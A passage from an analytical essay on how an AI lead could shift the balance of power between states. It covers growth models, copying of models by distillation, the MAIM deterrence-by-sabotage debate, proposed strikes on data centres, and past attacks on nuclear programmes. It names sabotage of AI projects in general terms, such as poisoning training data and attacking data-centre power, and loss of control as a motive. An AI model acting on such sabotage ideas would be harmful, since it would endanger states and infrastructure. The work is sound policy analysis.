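Much of the disagreement depends on whether the defender expects an attack. Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, so an attacker with complete surprise would have to find only a handful of submarines. A suspicious rival could send its launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea, and the attacker would then face most of the difficulties that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. The leader would therefore have to build an enormous military system without making its rival suspicious. It might disguise weapons in orbit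 as something civilian, but one successful spy could ruin the plan.

A big military build-up would give the rival years of visible warning. Winter-Levy is more worried about a breakthrough in analysis. If AI suddenly let the leader locate launchers in satellite images and intercepted signals that it already collects, the rival would see nothing new. The advantage might then become usable in months, though the leader would still have to trust it enough to risk its own cities. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

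How much certainty a state needs before it can use its lead is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long assumed that it matters a great deal whether the country loses two cities or twenty. A leading state willing to lose two cities would have a usable advantage much sooner than one unwilling to lose any, and its rival cannot be sure which kind of state it faces.

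### Economic growth

Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI raises the leader's growth to 20% a year while the rival keeps growing at 3%. After *t* years the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

*(1.20 / 1.03)^t*

which is about 1.17 after one year, 2.1 after five and 4.6 after ten. If the rival then manages to grow at 20% too, the gap stops widening but does not close. A rival that matches the leader's growth after one year stays 14% smaller, while one that takes five years stays less than half the leader's size.

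In this example, no year stands out as the moment to respond. The leader's economy grows by about 17% a year relative to the rival's, which might look like a boom in the first year. The rival is also getting richer, partly by trading with the leader. Each year, its government can reasonably conclude that a trade war would hurt it more than waiting another year. If it waits ten years, the leader's economy will be 4.6 times as large as its own.

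Tom Davidson asks how far this could go in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He sets military intervention aside and looks only at the economics. Once AI and robots can do all work, he argues, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth itself may accelerate. He illustrates this with the equation

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

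where *Y₀* is the economy's initial size and *k* is a constant. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one, even with the same technology. For example, take economies of 60 and 40 that initially grow at 3% and 2%. After 30 years they have reached 600 and 100, so the larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one to six times. The equation cannot hold for ever, since it makes the larger economy infinite after 33 years. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

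Trade complicates the argument because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could band together and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take American output from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, or about 70% of the world total. If the United States grew 20% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would pass half of world output after a little over seven years.

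The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what the leader had to invent, and American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. Much of the world's machinery and most of its workers are outside the United States, so an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong disagrees. The commenter expects leaks to stop once AI systems do the research and no human knows the secrets, and thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, would then be enough unless other countries attacked or imposed a very strong embargo.

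Davidson's objection seems the stronger one as long as companies sell access to their best models. A government that stopped those sales would make the lead last longer, but it would also give rivals an unusually clear sign of its aims.

### How quickly rivals copy AI models

In July 2026 AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones in cyber operations. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 separate cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

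The gap was about seven months for long attacks on simulated networks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests. The open models might have done slightly better if AISI had tuned them for the tests, but the comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap may be longer. It is unclear whether the July figure still holds after the jump to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. For that figure to hold, an open model would have to match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

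If the gap holds, a cyber advantage lasts for months, and the leader has some reason to use it before it disappears. Countering nuclear weapons would take longer. Pimpale thinks the leader needs two to five years to build its satellites and interceptors, so a rival that copied the leader's AI after seven months would have it for most of that time. His scenario therefore requires a much wider gap, which could open up if AI speeds up AI research or the leader gets better at keeping secrets. He suspects that leading laboratories are close together today largely because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them.

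Copying a model does not by itself give an army a usable military capability. An army that downloads GLM-5.2 still needs enough chips to run it at scale, data from its own sensors, weapons that can use the model's output, and officers who trust that output. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, criticises the assumption that a state which develops advanced AI will also integrate it effectively into its armed forces. The leader has to integrate its models too, and if its defence ministry is slow, it might lose its advantage to a rival with older models and a faster ministry.

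### The rival's possible responses

A rival has many options short of war. The table orders them roughly by how much evidence a cautious government would want before acting. The times are rough judgements and vary a great deal within each row.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost or risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Months for a model, years for weapons | Researchers and chips | The leader has a better product |
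| Theft or distillation | Days to months | Exposure of spies or accounts | The leader's model is worth copying |
| Hardening its own forces | Days for software, years for silos | Money and a higher risk of accidents | A threat is plausible |
| Trade restrictions | Months to impose, often years to hurt | Lost trade and retaliation | Trade is helping the leader pull ahead |
| Alliances | Months to years | Concessions to partners | Partners also see a threat |
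| Bargaining | Months to years | Concessions to the leader | Both sides believe in the lead |
| Sabotage | Months of preparation | Retaliation and loss of access | A particular project is dangerous |
| Attack | Hours to days once forces are ready | War, possibly nuclear | The threat is intolerable and nearly certain |

A simple calculation shows why the cheaper responses need less certainty. Let *p* be the probability that the lead is a real threat, *L* the loss if the rival does nothing, *e* the share of that loss which a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile if

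*p > C / (e × L)*

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the threat were real. Hardening that costs 2 and prevents 40% of the loss is worthwhile if the threat is more than 5% likely. Trade restrictions that cost 10 and prevent half the loss are worthwhile above 20%, and an attack that costs 60 and prevents 80% is worthwhile above 75%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, a government that starts out doubtful will choose the least expensive options first. Some of those may already be in use for other reasons. For example, Chinese companies would copy a better American model to sell more of their own, even if nobody in Beijing was worried about a strategic advantage.

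Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is among a rival's cheapest options. Pimpale cites Anthropic's report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax tried to copy Claude this way. Distillation is hard to prevent because the copier can spread its questions over many accounts. Stealing the model would save the thief the cost of training, but the files can run to several terabytes and are harder to take unnoticed.

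A rival can harden itself without knowing exactly what the leader is doing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do something similar by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Some hardening is slow. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, reports that China is building 350 new missile silos by the 2030s, but calls silos a poor way to survive a disarming strike. Other measures are quick but dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that driving launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch makes a state harder to disarm but more likely to have an accident.

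Trade restrictions work only while the leader depends on others. Pimpale expects both the United States and China to make their own chips by about 2030, after which neither could do much damage by cutting off the other's supply. Alliances may remain useful for longer. An attacker might have to disarm Britain and France as well as the United States, and countries that trade among themselves could keep more than half of world output outside the leader's control.

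A rival that starts with mild measures may lose time. Pimpale argues that early measures are far more effective than late ones, and that by the time a rival feels threatened enough to bomb data centres, it is probably too late. Bombing them would stop the leader from training new models, but the leader might still be able to run its existing ones, which takes much less computing power. Interference is therefore most effective when the evidence is weakest, and *e* may fall while a rival waits for an attack to pass the 75% test.

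Some responses also interfere with each other. Theft and sabotage require access to the same laboratories, and if the leader discovers the sabotage, the rival will probably lose its sources. Pimpale thinks a rational intelligence service would mostly steal, and save sabotage for when it urgently needed a delay. He estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together could slow the leader by several months. That is about as long as the present gap between closed and open models, so the delay could matter a great deal if the race is close but very little otherwise.

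Bargaining is the rival's least destructive option, but the leader has little reason to agree. It expects to be stronger next year, so it will want a deal that reflects its future power. Pimpale predicts that the terms would look shockingly bad to a rival that was only slightly behind, and that they would get worse every year. Even if the rival accepted them, the leader might break the agreement once it was strong enough. Pimpale suggests that the leader could put military technology or AI models in escrow, for release to the rival if the leader cheated. The leader would be more willing to negotiate if sabotage were already hurting it, since it could then agree to slow down in return for an end to the attacks. A rival may therefore want to prepare for sabotage long before it has enough evidence to justify carrying it out.

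## Preventive attack and sabotage when the shift is visible

Suppose the rival has seen the leader's AI project and understood it. The rival expects to be much weaker in two years and does not trust the leader to keep a bargain after that. It can accept the decline, or attack or sabotage the project while it still has the strength. Political scientists studied this choice long before AI, mostly in wars between rising and declining powers.

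### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now not to use that strength. The declining state may therefore fight even if it knows exactly how strong both sides are. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently different explanations of war to the same mechanism, a commitment problem caused by a large, rapid shift in power.

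A simple version of the argument has two periods. Two states share a prize that is worth 1 today and *V* over all later periods. The declining state wins a war with probability *p* if it fights today and *q* if it fights later, and a war costs it *c*. Whoever wins takes the whole prize from then on. If the declining state fights today, it can expect

*p(1 + V) − c*

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole of today's prize, which is 1. Later, the rising state has to offer only enough to prevent a war. A war would then be worth *qV − c* to the declining state, so the rising state offers that much, or nothing if the figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks today if

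*p(1 + V) − c > 1 + max(0, qV − c)*

where *max* means the larger of the two numbers in brackets.

Let *V* = 9, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, so that the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 10%. War today is worth 5 − *c*. If a war costs 2, fighting is worth 3 and waiting is worth 1, so the state attacks. If a war costs 4.5, fighting is worth only 0.5, and it waits. The dividing line is a cost of 4. (When the cost is below 0.9, the state would be willing to fight later too, which makes waiting worth 1.9 − *c*, but that is still less than 5 − *c*.)

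Both states would prefer a peaceful split, with 4 for the declining state and 6 for the rising one, to a war that would take 2 from each and leave each with an expected 3. To get its 4, the declining state would need all of today's prize and another 3 later. But by then the declining state would lose more from a war than it could expect to win, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over that 3.

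The speed of the shift matters as much as its direction. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 45%, it would never attack in this example, however little a war would destroy. It would lose only a little bargaining power later, and the rising state could compensate it with a larger share of the prize today. A large decline may therefore pass peacefully if it happens in small steps, even if the same decline in one step would cause a war.

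### What the terms mean for AI

The value of *V* depends on what a government believes about AI. If it regards AI as an ordinary industrial technology, the years after the lead becomes usable will seem no more important than any others. If it expects superintelligence, it may think nearly everything is at stake in those years. If *V* were 1 instead of 9, the declining state in the example would never attack, because a war for an even chance at a prize of 2 is worth no more than the 1 it can get from peace.

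In the model, *p* is the chance of winning everything. But a rival that destroyed the leader's data centres would only delay the project, and might have to attack again once the leader had rebuilt. Nor would the rival gain superintelligence itself. The model therefore exaggerates what an attack on AI can achieve. The other probability, *q*, is what the rival could still gain by force once the leader's systems are in use. It would be close to zero if AI gave the leader a reliable disarming strike, but might barely change if AI only made the leader richer.

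The cost, *c*, includes lost trade, casualties and retaliation, and between nuclear powers retaliation is by far the largest. Suppose a conventional war costs the rival 1 and a nuclear war costs it 100, ten times the value of the entire prize. If an attack has a probability *r* of leading to nuclear war, *c* is about 1 + 100*r*, and the rival attacks only if *r* is below 3%. A government that put the cost of nuclear war at only 20 would accept a risk of up to 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh a very large loss of power.

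Nuclear weapons also make waiting less dangerous. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. A state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade China either, and China could resist its threats on vital matters.

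Fearon doubts that AI will change this, because the rival has many ways to respond. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory, hide weapons on the seabed, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake where enemy submarines can't follow. In the example, suppose nuclear weapons guarantee the rival 3 of the later 9. Waiting is then worth 4 instead of 1, and the rival attacks only if a war costs less than 1.

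This argument is convincing about conquest but less so about gradual losses, since a government can hardly threaten nuclear war whenever a foreign company takes a market or a hacker breaks into a ministry's network. Fearon himself thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

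### The MAIM prediction and the MAIM advice

Sabotage might let a rival stop the leader without a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM, the idea of deterrence by sabotage. It predicts what states will do and advises them on how to keep the resulting standoff stable.

The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, is already the default. A rival has a reason to disable the leader's project because the leader might lose control of its AI, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control of a very powerful AI, which would still put its rivals' survival at risk. The risk of losing control goes beyond Fearon's commitment problem. Even a leader that could bind itself never to use its AI against anyone might lose control of it, so a promise of restraint wouldn't remove the motive for sabotage.

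Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with espionage and then turn to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres would be hard to protect, because building a large one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and insiders or hackers could still get at it. A leader that foresees this should expect rivals to disable its project before completion.

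"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. States should make clear which actions they consider more serious, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should improve their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from one that only serves customers. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff would last for some years while states worked out how to verify each other's AI development.

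The prediction and the advice can succeed or fail separately. States might sabotage each other as predicted and end up in an unintended war, or they might have no present intention of sabotaging anyone and still benefit from agreeing on which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence requires only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation," but this is a lot to require. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that countries do not yet operate on this understanding, and that nearly everyone currently seems to see training AI models as legitimate but not firing missiles at data centres.

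### Delaney's 25%

Delaney takes the United States as the leader, breaks the argument into three premises, and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives about a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both hold, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

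Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but his multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because he states the second and third probabilities on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Estimating probabilities this way is hard when the premises influence each other, and he may not have managed it. He notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

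If the 70%, 60% and 60% were instead overall averages, all three premises could hold together anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time. The likely error is smaller. For example, there might be an even chance that both governments take superintelligence very seriously. If they do, the three probabilities might be 90%, 80% and 40%, with the third low because the United States would be reluctant to give up something it expects so much from. If they don't, the probabilities might be 50%, 40% and 80%. The averages would match Delaney's, and the joint probability would be 22%. If taking superintelligence seriously instead made the United States more willing to back down, because it was also more afraid of losing control, the third probability would be 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, and the joint probability would be 33%.

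A bigger problem is that Delaney presents the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, when it is the chance that this delay happens and the United States also backs down. His second premise is itself a delay of at least six months, so on his own numbers the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The estimate also leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the United States expects sabotage and never begins to race, so China never has to attack. The second premise is then false because there is no attack, even though deterrence has worked.

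The 60% for Chinese action is probably the most doubtful of the three numbers. China might prefer to copy the American system, and the United States could expand its projects so gradually that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney responds to the second point by arguing that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure its aircraft would never be shot down. He also expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. He thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

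### Whether the threat of sabotage deters

In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply to critics, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question why a leader would give in to a threat of sabotage, since it loses its AI programme whether it gives in or carries on and is sabotaged. If success is worth 10 and there is a 90% chance of sabotage, carrying on is worth 1 on average and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters only if the wasted money or some further punishment outweighs that expected gain of 1.

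Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to continue. The rival could raise the pressure step by step, forcing the leader to spend money on protection instead of research. If the leader refused all talks and kept fortifying its data centres, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state expecting such a response would continue regardless. Their argument makes MAIM more plausible, but also makes it less like deterrence and more like a long campaign of disruption. Each stronger measure would increase the risk of war, which the rival would have to be willing to accept.

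Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in most respects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it and can almost certainly destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state might not know when a rival's AI had become too dangerous, and it couldn't be sure that sabotage would work. The leading state could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, or threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response.

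Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a rival acts because a project threatens it, as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, and not in retaliation, so it doesn't need to know who attacked whom. They are right, and this changes how the objection about attribution applies. If the victim cannot identify the saboteur, the saboteur runs less risk, so sabotage becomes more likely, but it also becomes less useful as a warning. A leader whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software bug, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to provide cover.

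Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on thresholds is less successful. They propose a fairly clear threshold, AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy, and argue that vaguer threats can also work. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down by cyberattack although the United States has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response. But the same threat of nuclear retaliation worries Wildeford and Delaney. If it deters foreign hackers from attacking power stations, it may also deter them from attacking data centres, which they must be able to disrupt for MAIM to work.

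The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for superintelligence is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect international norms to shift to reflect this, much as they shifted to accept mutual assured destruction. They may be right, but the timing matters a lot. If a rival attacked a data centre while the leader's public still considered it an ordinary business, the leader would come under strong pressure to retaliate.

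### Why other analysts expect less war

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They reissued the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

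Burdette and Demelash's low estimate does not directly contradict MAIM, because they would count a decade of cyberattacks on training runs as peace if no missiles were fired. The same decade would confirm MAIM's prediction, since Hendrycks and colleagues consider bombing probably unnecessary and expect most sabotage to be covert. The two accounts do disagree about who is more likely to strike, since MAIM is mainly about states trying to stop a leader.

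The bargaining model suggests why the holder of a monopoly might be more dangerous than its rival. Suppose the leader would win a war today with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. With *V* at 9 as before, the leader would accept losses from war of up to 8, twice as much as the declining state in the first example. The leader now expects to decline, and it has better weapons than its rival. A rival worried about attack would therefore have to watch for one both before and after the leader gains its monopoly.

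Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a reason to use force and deterrence then failed. He observes that most writing on the subject concentrates on the first condition, although many hostile governments have been deterred in the past. He also warns against assuming that China wants to stop American AI. China could let the United States develop the technology first, steal the results, and try to make better use of them.

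Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three categories: make it unlikely to work, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. The first works less well against cheap attacks. An army will not usually invade with a 5% chance of success, because invasions are expensive, but a hacker might well try at those odds. Threatening punishment is difficult when the victim can't prove who was responsible, or when the attack is too small to justify a war. A state that is losing the race may also be willing to exchange attacks, since it has less to lose if both sides' AI industries suffer. Making peace more attractive can matter in desperate situations, such as Japan's in 1941, when a government attacks because it finds the alternative unbearable.

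Mueller notes that these methods can conflict, because a state can't both maximise its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. MAIM favours vulnerability, while Mueller's later work with Frelinger on riding out the transition to AGI favours resilience. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The case for resilience is stronger for a country that fears attack, because resilience reduces the attacker's chance of success and doesn't rely on the attacker's good sense. But a leading state that suddenly began moving its data centres underground would give its rivals a reason to strike before the work was finished.

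In another chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI itself could help governments forecast the consequences of their actions and avoid misunderstandings. She assumes that the main governments and companies could follow each other's progress reasonably well through published tests or the amount of computing power in use.

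Kreps's argument addresses wars that start by mistake. In Fearon's and Powell's models, however, a declining state can attack even with complete information. Faster development would make the shift in power steeper, giving a state that sees it coming more reason to attack. Transparency could add to the danger by removing any remaining doubt that the leader was about to pull ahead. Kreps may well be right about the present, when most governments don't know what to expect from AI. Once they are convinced that a decisive shift is coming, faster development is more likely to raise the risk of war than to lower it.

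Because so much depends on what leaders believe, Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI. In his commentary on the RAND study, Clark describes this as a trap for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become may increase the risk of a preventive attack, but keeping quiet will leave officials unprepared. Mueller doubts that the US government could lower expectations much, because AI companies attract investment by raising them.

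### Stokes's proposal for strikes on data centres

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what the United States should do if China made a surprise breakthrough and was about to develop AGI first. It discusses diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes. The report brought the possibility of bombing data centres, already discussed in papers on deterrence, into newspaper headlines.

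The idea became more extreme as it spread. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents strikes as something Stokes recommends and says his report treats AGI as inevitable. The report's summary takes no position on whether or when AGI will emerge. Even in the passages TechRadar quotes, Stokes ranks the options by risk. He thinks cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous choice. At an event after publication, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is contingency planning, but it would make a strike easier to carry out.

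The Chinese reaction is a small test of the MAIM advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that neither side is surprised or races. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and expressed fear that such ideas could enter official policy because CNAS is close to the US government. It treated the report as evidence of American aggression and did not suggest that China slow its AI development. One editorial can't show what Chinese officials think, but it does suggest that a threat intended to stabilise the race might easily be taken as a reason to speed up or to arm.

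During its conflict with the United States in March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reported that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline. They weaken the argument that nobody would bomb a data centre, although Iran was attacking infrastructure in use during a war, not trying to prevent a future shift in power.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

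Nuclear programmes are the closest thing to evidence of how states respond to a visible shift in power, because a new arsenal is a large, sudden and lasting gain in strength that rivals have often seen coming. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two early cases to show how far fear can push people. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States attacked neither country.

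| Programme | What rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Some Americans urged preventive war, and Washington did not attack | First Soviet test in 1949 |
| China, early 1960s | US officials studied strikes and sounded out Moscow, but did not attack | First Chinese test in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued enrichment in secret |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared strike options, then negotiated | First North Korean test in 2006 |
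| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor under construction | Syria did not get a weapon |
| Iran, 2002–25 | Sabotage, sanctions and negotiation, then Israeli and American bombing in June 2025 | Heavy damage, with the length of the delay in dispute |

Three of these six cases ended in bombing, but famous cases like these exaggerate how common attacks are. By the usual counts, about thirty states have at least explored nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Other states have bombed three of those states' programmes outside an existing war (Iraq's, Syria's and Iran's), or about one in ten. Counting wartime attacks adds Germany, because the Allies sabotaged and bombed its heavy-water supply in Norway during the Second World War. Ten states built nuclear weapons, and none of them suffered an open military attack on its programme before it had its first weapon. The rate for detected programmes is probably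 somewhat higher than one in ten, because rivals never noticed some of the thirty or had no reason to fear them.

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either in peacetime if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged widely. All three conditions would hold for an American attack on a Chinese AI project, but only the first and third would hold for a Chinese attack on an American one. The study covers programmes in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much a nuclear arsenal discourages an attack.

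The bargaining model easily explains American restraint in the early cases. In the late 1940s the United States had few atomic bombs, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. War would have been destructive and victory far from certain, even though the United States alone had the bomb. American officials later detected China's nuclear programme and considered attacking it. A 1964 State Department study concluded that Chinese nuclear weapons would not change the balance enough to justify the military and political risks of an attack, and officials decided to accept a nuclear-armed China. They may have been right, since the two countries have not fought a war since China's first nuclear test.

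A state can wait many years before attacking a rival's nuclear programme, as the case of Iran shows. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002. Over the next two decades, Iran's opponents tried sanctions, negotiations, assassinations and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged its centrifuges. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined on 22 June. By then Iran had accumulated a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which made the threat look more urgent. An attack had also become less dangerous for Israel, because in the previous year it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran relied on to retaliate, and damaged Iran's air defences. Both changes favoured an attack, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

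An open attack on an AI project is probably less likely than the nuclear record suggests, and sabotage is probably more likely. The United States and China can both reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, which none of the countries in the table could do at the time, although North Korea may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two in 1994. Hackers have far more ways into an AI project than they had into a uranium plant, and attackers might persuade themselves that nobody would trace the damage. But someone who expects superintelligence would think far more is at stake than in any of the nuclear cases, so even a dangerous attack would seem worthwhile to them.

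The delays also give reason to doubt that rivals would act in time. Iran's opponents used sabotage for years before bombing, and 23 years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the attack. A rival that moved ten times as fast would still need more than two years.

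## Acting on uncertain evidence of a hidden advance

In the bargaining model of preventive war, the declining state knows exactly how much power it is about to lose. A real rival would have to use photographs of a data centre, some trade records and perhaps a spy's report to estimate how likely it was that the leader had made a secret advance, and decide how sure it needed to be before responding. The leader would have to guess how likely a secret project was to be discovered, since a lower chance of discovery makes the project more attractive.

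### Racing without seeing the other side

In the simplest models of an AI race, rivals have no evidence about each other's actions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without seeing the other's choice, either a baseline pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety. One country develops AGI first and receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the extra risk of catastrophe.

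A country that expects the other to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will pay *c* in any case. If it expects the other to stay at the baseline, it should accelerate only if

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

The left-hand side is the value of a better chance of being first. If this value exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off at the baseline. If it is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, as in the trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman.

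As an invented example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, so that the better chance of being first is worth 1.8. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate, and each can expect 6 instead of the 7 it would get if both held back. If *c* is 3, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Its own choice | Other country stays at baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 2.2 |
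| Accelerated | 5.8 | 4 |

Holding back is now better by 1.2 if the other country holds back, and worse by 1.8 if it doesn't. A country should therefore accelerate if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to be accelerating. Abraham and colleagues don't need this threshold, because in their equilibria each country correctly anticipates what the other will do. But the threshold shows when intelligence about the other country is useful. A good spy could change the decision when *c* is 3, but not when *c* is 1, because accelerating is then better whatever the other country does.

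Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), adds sabotage. In Root's first game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when he adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, or "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Because sabotage is the dominant strategy in the first game, a country would sabotage its rival without any evidence that the rival was doing anything. Real governments are usually more cautious, partly because they can lose spies when an operation fails.

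Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated play. In their longer game, AGI may arrive in each round, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. They can agree to hold back and to punish cheating by accelerating permanently. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if ordinary progress yields higher returns when both countries hold back than when both accelerate.

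The punishment can start only when the other country notices the cheating, which in this game takes one round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats has a 10% chance that the race will end before punishment begins. If the other country needed five rounds to notice, the chance would be 41%. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment depends on detection and that real countries may have private information or read the same facts differently. But no country in their games has to interpret a doubtful warning.

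### How warnings change belief

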